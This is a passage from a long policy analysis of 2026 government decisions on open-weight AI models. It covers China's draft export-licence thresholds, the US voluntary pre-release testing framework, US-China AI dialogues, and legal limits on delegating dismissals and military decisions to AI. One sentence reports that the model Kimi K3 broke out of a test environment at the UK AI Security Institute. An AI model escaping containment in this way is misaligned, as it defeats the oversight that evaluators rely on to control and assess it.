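Researchers could combine vendors' records with surveys of dismissed workers. Suppose closed services handled 9,000 automated dismissals a year before the rule and none after it. If total dismissals fell by 1,000 and managers personally decided 6,000 more than before, 2,000 would remain unexplained. Some of those might have moved to self-hosted models, while others might be cases that managers claimed to have reviewed but had only approved with a click. Researchers could try to distinguish these by asking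 a sample of firms for their software records, although firms that had broken the rule would be the least likely to provide them.

Until somebody does this, the technical evidence supports only a rough ranking. Open models already seem capable of short, private judgements, and a firm can run them on its own machines, so leakage for these judgements would depend mostly on inspectors. Long and complex work leaks less easily because open models are less reliable at it and need rented hardware, but both barriers are falling. None of the tests can show whether leakage under a dismissal rule would be closer to 10% or 50%. In the worked example, that difference decided whether a state that put v at 2 would do better with a use-only agreement or also need to limit releases.

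## Government decisions of 2026: what China and the United States did when openness met security

By 2026 AI models had become good enough at hacking to worry security officials in both China and the United States, and each government had to decide how to treat open-weight models. China proposed export licences for its most capable models, but promised to grant them automatically to developers who publish their weights. The United States set up voluntary tests for new models but left out open-weight ones. These decisions are better evidence of each government's priorities than speeches, but only to the extent that the government gave something up.

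### From the July meetings to Announcement No. 48

Before it published anything, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and others in mid-2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Webster analyses in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Alibaba and ByteDance kept their best models closed while Z.AI published its own, so the talks covered closed models as well as open ones. It was unclear whether any limits would take effect. Webster noted that Beijing already had the power to restrict open releases, and inferred that officials were not yet worried enough to use it.

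On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China prohibits or restricts (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

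MOFCOM has revised this catalogue regularly since 2001. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, writes that recent additions have mostly been technologies in which China dominates world production, such as methods for processing rare earths and making magnets. That history suggests both commercial and security motives. ChinaTalk classes the entries on frontier models and chip design as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on hacking and training data as mainly protecting state security. The two aims overlap, because Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was itself a matter of national security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese analysts cited both aims.

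### Which models would need a licence

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of any large model that meets one of three thresholds. Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and methods for speeding up training.

The first threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An American executive order of 2023 and SB 53, a California law on AI, also used 10²⁶. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached this threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth as much.

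The second threshold is 2 trillion parameters, which fits Chinese models better because many of them use a "mixture of experts" design that activates only a small part of the network at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The parameter threshold covers the model regardless of how much text Alibaba used.

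A model also needs a licence if it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export. The ministries would consult public evaluations of factors including overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and the number of requests a model receives worldwide. The ministries do not name a ranking, and ChinaTalk points out that existing rankings often disagree. A model with mediocre abilities might need a licence just because it is popular.

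| Model | Training compute of 10²⁶ | 2 trillion parameters | Top ten | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | No | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Probably on some measure | Above the threshold, but already published |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Alibaba) | No | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Probably on some measure | Above the threshold |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | No | Yes | Unclear | Above the threshold |
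| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | No | No | Probably on some measure | Depends on the ranking, but already published |
| Qwen 3.8-27B (Alibaba) | No | No, 27 billion | Only on a narrow measure | Probably free to export |

ChinaTalk counts one more model above 2 trillion parameters, Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.AI have models near or above 1 trillion, so their next models could exceed the 2 trillion threshold. A developer could stop at 1.9 trillion to stay below it, but if the model performed well, the top-ten test would probably still apply.

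The thresholds would do little to reduce leakage under a rule on dismissals, because an employer could rank its drivers with a model like Qwen 3.8-27B, which probably needs no licence. The controls would matter more under a cap on all delegated work, because such a cap would mostly affect tasks that need the largest models.

The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A top-ten model loses that status automatically once ten others overtake it. China has therefore drafted something close to a release limit that moves with the frontier, although it does not currently plan to use it to stop releases.

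### Agents and hacking tools

Several entries concern AI agents. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a ban on exporting high-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The Chinese wording in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) limits the ban to agents used exclusively or mainly for those purposes, so it would probably not cover a general office assistant that a ministry happens to use.

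Exporters would need a licence for other agent technologies above certain levels of performance. These technologies include those for planning tasks, coordinating several agents, using tools and making strategic decisions against opponents. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the criteria include an agent's success rate, its accuracy and how deeply it can carry out a task.

A firm could delegate a lot of work to an agent that does well on these measures. But the draft restricts only who outside China may obtain the technology. A delivery company in Shenzhen could let a restricted agent dismiss all its drivers without breaking the export rules.

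The ministries are strictest about hacking. They would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, a tool defenders also need, would require a licence if the AI met certain benchmarks.

Training data can also make a model sensitive. A service model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" could not be exported, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, if the developer meets other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing that data.

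### Why publication would be easier than a private sale

On the day of the announcement, MOFCOM's spokesperson told journalists that developers who publish AI technology as open source could get an automatic licence, which would essentially let them export as soon as they had filed. The same arrangement would cover Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper.

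The treatment of a model above the thresholds would therefore depend on how a foreign company obtained it.

| Route to a foreign company | Proposed treatment | Who could see how the company uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's app or API | Not an export of technology | The developer |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available | The developer |
| A private copy on the company's machines | Export, with an ordinary licence | The company |
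| Newly published weights | Export, with an automatic licence available | The company |
| Weights published earlier | Outside the controls | The company |

Officials could examine and refuse the sale if Moonshot wanted to sell an unpublished model to one bank in Jakarta, but Moonshot could expect a licence at once if it published the weights for everyone, including the bank. This difference makes more sense if officials value an open ecosystem for its influence and want to stop companies from quietly transferring technology to a foreign partner than if they mainly wanted to keep dangerous technology away from strangers.

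The automatic licence would apply only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a prohibited hacking tool. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised licences as exemptions already in force, and Akin notes that MOFCOM has not released all the details.

Publication also changes a technology's legal status. A developer needs a licence to publish its weights because the release is an export, but once they are published, the weights are in the public domain and nobody needs a licence. Beijing can therefore control only the first release. Whether weights published without permission would also count as public depends on the final rules.

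The spokesperson promised additional support for technology exports to members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation, when they need the technology for training, sharing or joint rule-making. That gives countries a reason to join. It also lets Beijing restrict the general release of models while still supplying its partners, which would reduce the diplomatic harm to China from a release limit but would not help countries outside the organisation.

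### Registration since October

The licences are still a proposal, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. It must also register exports already under way. MOFCOM can extend the duty to other situations by notice. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which MOFCOM required registration while still collecting comments.

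One of these situations resembles Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to the purchase in December 2025, but a Chinese security review later led to its reversal. Under the new rules, officials could use export controls to stop a similar sale, even if the company had moved its legal home abroad.

None of the listed situations explicitly mentions open-source publication. But the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-source publication. The ministry learns from each filing what a company wants to send abroad and why, which would help it set the final thresholds.

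DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have registered quickly. According to a 22 October post from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, both had registered and then completed open-source releases and licences for use overseas. If so, the process took six days at most. The account had an interest in reassuring developers, and ITHome, a Chinese technology site that relayed the post, did not identify the models or independently confirm the claim.

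Registering a technology is not the same as getting permission to export it, so *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews, goes too far when it describes the two registrations as an approval. The case suggests that officials did not obstruct two prominent developers in the first week, but it provides little evidence of what they would do with a model that alarmed them.

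### What developers changed before release

Webster had suggested two signs that Beijing was limiting open releases: developers keeping their best models closed after previously publishing them, and open models appearing with limits the government required. By November, something resembling each had happened.

Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced its new flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson connect these steps to the proposed export ban on hacking tools. The connection is plausible, because a prohibited technology would not qualify for an automatic licence, and weakening a model's hacking skills is one way to avoid the prohibition.

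The timing doesn't settle the question, though. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August, after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems. That was two months before the draft but after the July report of meetings with the ministry. Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, while DeepSeek and Moonshot went on publishing theirs.

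Developers also had their own reasons to worry about hacking. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' abilities would soon make real harm possible.

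Officials do not seem to have objected to Alibaba's decision. This is only weak evidence for Lambert's view that Chinese companies chose openness themselves, because a ministry that was considering limits on advanced models had little reason to object.

The draft may have hastened some releases. ChinaTalk notes that developers have an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the final rules arrive, because published technology would fall outside the controls. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the comment period was still open, though it may have planned that date long before. Any government that announces a release limit in advance creates the same incentive, so two states that negotiated one in public for a year could expect a rush of releases before it took effect.

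The comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin said the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both still unsettled. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so registration appears to be the only part in force. In early November, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said the country would speed up new safety standards for developers.

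### The American testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI on 2 June. The order lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing those models. Companies take part voluntarily, and the White House does not plan to publish the details.

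Public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from anonymous sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people who said that the tests would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Xinhua, summarising American media reports, describes an exemption for American open-weight models. The Straits Times report mentioned earlier adds that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt.

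These accounts are compatible if the framework specifies only which models it covers. According to Xinhua's summary, the government is asking for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, probably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests would then not cover open-weight models of any nationality or closed Chinese models. The phrase "American exemption" is accurate but makes the framework sound more favourable to American developers than it is.

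According to Xinhua, the US government might review an open-weight model later if its abilities improved sharply. Dahlkamp and colleagues do not mention this, but they note that open models are less advanced than the best closed American ones. The exemption may therefore depend on that current lag rather than on a principle that open models should go untested. If an American company released an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones, the White House would have to decide whether the exemption still applied.

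The exemption looks odd on security grounds alone, because a test before release is more useful for an open model, which its developer cannot withdraw afterwards. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in hacking, so a skill that officials wanted to examine in a closed model could soon become available to everyone without being tested first.

American officials examine open models after release, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. They can use such tests to warn companies about new threats, but the tests come too late to keep anyone from getting the weights.

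The framework contained none of the restrictions on open weights that 32 technology companies and industry organisations had warned against in their July letter. Officials could have made the same decision without the letter, since the White House already supported open weights. Voluntary tests still put pressure on developers, as some industry representatives told American media that releasing a model without a review would be risky. Open-weight developers therefore benefit somewhat from being left out of the tests.

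### What Washington restricted instead

The Commerce Department was much stricter with Anthropic, a closed developer, in its June order on Fable 5. That month, a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities reported that the department had barred foreign users from two AI models. By 6 July, a later issue had reported that the department had withdrawn its export controls on Anthropic's core models. Washington had closed and reopened access to a model within four weeks, which it could not have done if the developer had published the weights.

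That episode makes it hard to judge how firmly Washington supports openness. Webster points out that leading American developers do not publish their best models, so nobody has seen whether the government would stop them from doing so. The order to Anthropic suggests that the government might step in.

Some officials have also wanted to restrict Chinese models, though The Decoder reported that they preferred selective bans to blanket restrictions. A selective ban might forbid defence contractors to use Qwen. The government would face the same difficulty as an inspector enforcing a use limit, and a contractor could also use a derivative with a different name. The ban would not reduce delegation, because the contractor could switch to an American model and delegate just as many decisions.

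In November Washington instead restricted the computing power that Chinese developers use abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). It covers certain data centres outside China that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue providing these services, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

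Z.AI had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November. A source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major models could grow from about six months to more than a year.

A delay of that length would increase the frontier lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of 64 days at release. If no developer published a better open model before its successor, that lag would grow to about eight months if the successor took half a year, and to about fourteen months if it took a full year. These are upper estimates, because other developers would probably narrow the gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship releases, while efforts to stop distillation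 would affect smaller updates more immediately.

The effect of the American rule also depends on hardware inside China. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on foreign data centres, and that Z.AI and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on domestic systems. If those systems can support long training runs, the rule will be much less effective.

Washington can thus slow the supply of Chinese open weights without Beijing's agreement. If Chinese companies publish fewer strong models anyway, Beijing would give up less by promising in an agreement to limit releases. But Chinese officials may see the rule as an attempt to hold the country back and become less willing to negotiate. Washington could also relax the rule as part of the chips-for-restraint bargain described earlier.

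### What each government put first

Beijing has put preventing hacking ahead of openness, and openness ahead of reviewing individual releases. It would ban exports of offensive tools, but its automatic licences would remove most of officials' power to stop a developer from publishing an advanced model. Intellectual property takes priority when a company wants to sell itself or a private copy of its model to a foreign buyer.

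This order could change without a new law. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is still letting models out but is making clear that it can stop them. The ministry could do that by replacing automatic licences with case-by-case review. It might want to if Chinese models overtook American ones, because publication would then give more away to competitors. A Chinese promise to stop releases would then be shallow, because China would already have its own reason to stop them.

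The licensing system could nevertheless make such a promise more believable. In the coordination game described earlier, each state stops releasing models only if it is confident that the other will stop too. Once the licences are in force, Beijing would know which companies planned to release models and could refuse them licences.

The United States has no comparable system for open weights. Its tests are voluntary, and the framework leaves out the developers that a release limit would have to bind. The June order shows that the Commerce Department can move quickly against a closed model, but its power to stop an American company from publishing weights is untested. China would therefore have more reason to doubt that the United States could make its companies comply with a promised limit than the United States would have to doubt that China could.

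Neither government has yet had to give up much for its choice. American open-weight models still trail the frontier by months, so leaving them untested carried limited risk. China let DeepSeek and MiniMax go ahead after they filled in a form. The choice would be harder if Moonshot wanted to publish a model that could reliably break into power grids, or if an American company wanted to publish one as capable as OpenAI's best. A refusal in either case would show that the government could give up some openness for security, but not that it would do the same to keep people in charge of dismissals.

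### Delegation at home

Neither Announcement No. 48 nor the American framework limits what a domestic company may hand over to AI. The Chinese draft covers technology that leaves the country, and the American framework tests a model's capabilities before release. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that controls on hacking tools would help keep AI under human control, but here, as in Xi's speech, human control seems to mean preventing loss of control, not having a person approve each decision.

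China has addressed delegation more directly in its guidelines on developing and using AI agents. Its cyberspace, economic planning and industry regulators issued them in May 2026, as Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports. According to a summary on a security blog, appsecadventures' *chinas first policy framework for ai* (2026), the guidelines distinguish between decisions reserved for people, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. The summary also mentions stricter filing, testing and certification in finance, healthcare, government and the courts.

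A blog summary is weak evidence of what Chinese regulators will require, and guidelines are not binding rules with penalties. But if regulators did reserve dismissal decisions for people, Chinese employers would face a limit much like California's, and Beijing could enforce it without changing its export catalogue.

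## The diplomatic and legal record: which limits states that promote open weights have accepted

States that promote open weights have accepted several limits on delegating decisions to AI. Most of the international limits concern weapons and are not legally binding. The binding limits are mostly domestic laws about decisions by companies and public authorities. These limits leave developers free to publish weights.

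### Human control over nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

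The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and does not define control or provide for any checks. It is also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, at least for the United States. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China had been less explicit, so its agreement was somewhat more informative.

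An officer could comply with the statement and still rely heavily on a machine, for example by approving a launch minutes after an AI system reported incoming missiles. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wants the two governments to add detailed rules for assessing such risks. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He also wants other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to make the commitment.

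Open weights hardly weaken this limit, because a government controls its own launch systems and downloading a model such as Qwen does not give anyone a missile. Military secrecy would make compliance extremely difficult to check, but that secrecy would be just as strict if every model were closed. Both governments could therefore accept the limit without changing their policies on open weights. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

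### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2019 its parties, including the United States, China, France and India, endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles are not binding. Responsibility is also a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be responsible for a drone that chose its own target.

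The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a treaty. Supporters of stricter rules have therefore also gone to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority but cannot bind its members. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a resolution that called for urgent action on autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States and France supported it and China abstained. India voted against it, preferring to keep the subject within the convention.

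China has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that it considers unacceptable, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2022 proposal listed five characteristics, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so an army could presumably avoid the ban by adding an off switch. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target.

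France accepted a somewhat stronger commitment in February 2025, when it and about two dozen other governments declared in Paris that they would not let a weapon operating completely outside human control make life-and-death decisions. Because of the word "completely", the commitment does not rule out a weapon that a person supervises loosely.

Open weights matter more here than for nuclear weapons. An armed group could adapt a downloaded model to help a drone recognise vehicles, and the developer could not withdraw it. The group would not be violating any of these commitments, because it never made them. A signatory's army is bound by its government's commitments whichever model it uses, so open weights don't make it much easier for the signatory to cheat. They do make those commitments less valuable to other countries, which still face armed groups with capable drones.

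### A European treaty and two summit statements

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI that binds only those that ratify it. The United States and the EU signed it that month, and Japan signed in February 2025. China has not signed.

Under the convention, a party must give people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially influenced, if those decisions significantly affect their human rights. It must also consider whether any uses are incompatible enough with human rights to warrant a moratorium or a ban. A worker at a public hospital could use the first requirement to challenge an automated dismissal, but neither requires a person to make the decision.

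These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the same duties or take other measures that serve the convention's purpose. The convention does not cover national defence. Self-hosting does not change a hospital's duties, though it may make the hospital the only holder of the records the worker needs.

The summit texts are weaker. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including France, China, India and Japan, endorsed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while Britain said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The statement contained no limit on delegation,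 so neither refusal shows how the two governments would respond to one.

At the New Delhi summit a year later, the United States joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing a voluntary declaration on AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. The American endorsement is therefore little evidence that the United States would accept a binding limit.

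### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements. According to AI Safety in China, he said the talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which include criminals, terrorists and private hacking groups. The Chinese announcement did not mention this aim or give other details of the agenda.

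Trump himself sounded less committed. Geopolitechs reports that when Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said that it was hard to add them while competing, but that he wanted some.

The first session took place in September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it as part of their existing trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement published by Wallstreetcn. This arrangement could make it easier to exchange a limit on AI for looser chip controls, because the same officials deal with both. It could also make the AI talks vulnerable to trade disputes.

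Before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Bessent said the two sides had discussed cyberattacks by non-state actors and agents that behave uncontrollably, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The visit produced a formal dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither contains a limit on delegation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

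The White House did not explain who would run the incident channel or which events would require a report. Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier on Chinese computing power, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. Open weights would leave a gap in that system, because Moonshot cannot report what Kimi K3 does on other people's computers. Whoever runs the model would have to report instead, and a small firm may not recognise that an incident has occurred.

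Both announcements scheduled another exchange for November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Either subject could have involved open weights. The US testing framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, so US testing practice would be of little help to China, which has many more of the leading open-weight models.

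Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the same interview he also gave a narrower version, that a human must be involved before either side launches a major military operation (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This version would allow a general to order an attack and let a swarm of drones choose every target.

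The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the 2024 nuclear statement remains the firmer commitment.

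The leaders' meeting loosely satisfied the November deadline. The dialogue was separate from that meeting, and United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. The report was published before that date, so it is evidence that a session was planned, but not that it took place.

Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention open weights as a subject of the talks. Someone may still have raised them, since governments leave a lot out of such accounts. Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, but he did not ask China to stop publishing models. He proposed instead that American companies stay ahead, and in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) he calls those companies "our shield".

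### Why free downloads undermine the aim of May

Bessent's aim is demanding but coherent for a closed model, because the developer controls who gets access. Once the weights are published, a start-up in Jakarta and a gang that extorts hospitals can both download them without identifying themselves.

A use limit cannot close this gap. The dismissal rule relies on employers that can be located and penalized, and most of them would probably comply if inspections were credible. A gang already breaks the law, so another rule on how it may use AI would make no difference. The only effective controls come before publication, when developers can withhold a model or remove its most dangerous skills. An agreement to keep powerful models from non-state actors therefore needs some form of release limit, whereas a limit on delegation may not.

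Keeping only the best closed models secure would achieve Bessent's aim for just a few months. At the lag of four to seven months that AISI estimated for hacking, an open model would match the most capable hacking model of May 2026 between September and December. Defenders could use the delay to repair their software.

China's draft export controls, which favour publication over private sales, conflict with that aim. But the two governments could base an agreement on the precaution Tencent reportedly took with its Hy4 model. Developers would test each model and remove the skills that most help attackers before releasing it. This would preserve most of what China gains from openness, as long as users could not easily train those skills back in.

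Some Chinese experts are already wary of a broader agreement. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control, but warned in May against using AI security as an excuse to treat civilian AI and open-source models as security threats. She does not speak for the government, but her position fits Xi's diplomacy. He recently proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

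An agreement on non-state actors would also do little to support the dismissal rule, because employers can rank their drivers using models that have no hacking skills.

### Binding rules at home

Domestic law contains the strongest limits on what companies may delegate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system. Systems that help decide promotions and dismissals count as high-risk. An employer that uses such a system must assign a competent person to oversee it. The article is binding, but these duties do not apply yet.

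Employers cannot avoid the Act by downloading an open model. The Act's exemption for open-source systems excludes high-risk uses, and a company that turns a general model into a system for choosing whom to dismiss takes on the developer's duties. The European Union therefore supports open models and regulates this use of them in the same law. But the human oversight it requires is weaker than a rule that a person decide every case. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can stop the system might satisfy Article 14 without considering any driver individually.

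The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, comes closer to the dismissal rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are needed for a contract, made with the person's consent or authorised by law. If an employer relies on a contract or consent, the worker can still demand that a person intervene.

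China has a similar law. Since November 2021, Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law has let people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The wording seems broad enough to cover dismissals. But a dismissed worker has to know that a machine made the decision and then object to it, which is a much weaker safeguard than requiring a manager to decide.

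The Chinese guidelines on agents, which reserve some decisions for people, could add to that protection if regulators made them binding. In a labour case that Beijing's authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not dismiss a mapping worker merely because AI had taken over his work. The ruling makes it harder to replace people with AI, but it does not restrict who or what may decide on a dismissal.

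All these rules cover self-hosted models, as California's SB 947 does, and inspectors would face the same shortage of outside records.

### Soldiers, companies and publishers

The record only partly supports the idea that states accept limits most readily on their own armed forces, less readily on companies, and only reluctantly on the release of weights.

| Who is limited | Example | Legal force | Effect of downloaded models |
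|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | US-China statement of 2024 | None | Almost none |
| Other armed forces | UN principles of 2019 | None | Small for signatories, larger for armed groups outside the commitment |
| Public authorities | Council of Europe convention | Binding after ratification | Harder to obtain evidence |
| Companies | AI Act, Chinese data law | Binding at home | Harder to obtain evidence |
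| Developers who publish weights | No international limit in this record | None | Not applicable |

Talks between rivals address military uses of AI first. On the day he met Xi, Trump said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Bessent, Trump still accepted a principle for military decisions. He would probably have considered a cap on what American companies may delegate to AI to be globalist regulation.

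The order reverses when a commitment is legally binding. The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both cover civilian decisions, but the Act excludes military systems and the convention excludes national defence. Governments evidently find it easy to promise human control over weapons in general terms but do not want a court to enforce the promise. They have accepted enforceable rules for companies at home but avoided making detailed promises to each other on companies. The main exception is the Council of Europe convention, though it lets each government choose how to deal with private companies.

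Part of the explanation may be who benefits. A law that lets workers contest automated dismissals protects people in the country that passed it, so a government has a reason to act whether or not others do. Military restraint mainly benefits a country's adversaries, which makes an international promise more useful but also more tempting to break. If the promise is worded vaguely, a government can make it without giving up any weapon it wants.

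The evidence on release is more consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. China's 2026 draft also covers advanced weights and makes publishing them easier than transferring them privately. The United States and China have both tried to control private transfers of powerful models while leaving open release largely alone.

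China's proposed ban on exporting hacking tools and the EU's testing duties for systemic-risk models are partial counterexamples, because both cover free releases. A state that promotes openness can therefore accept some conditions on release when it fears a specific danger. But both measures are unilateral, so each government can relax its own without breaking a promise to anyone. Neither was a response to the delegation of decisions to AI.

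## Historical comparisons: states that promoted what they agreed to limit

Neither China nor the United States has yet accepted an international limit that would significantly hinder its open-weight strategy, but governments have faced similar choices over other products, with very different outcomes. The United States promoted nuclear energy abroad while trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and later encouraged its software industry while restricting the encryption it could export. China joined a treaty against smoking while owning the world's largest cigarette maker.

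### Nuclear energy: technology in exchange for inspection

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share peaceful nuclear technology through a new international agency. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. It wanted customers for its reactor industry and the goodwill of countries that might otherwise turn to the Soviet Union. It also hoped that recipients would accept checks on how they used its help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took on both the promotion of nuclear energy and the inspections, and it still does both.

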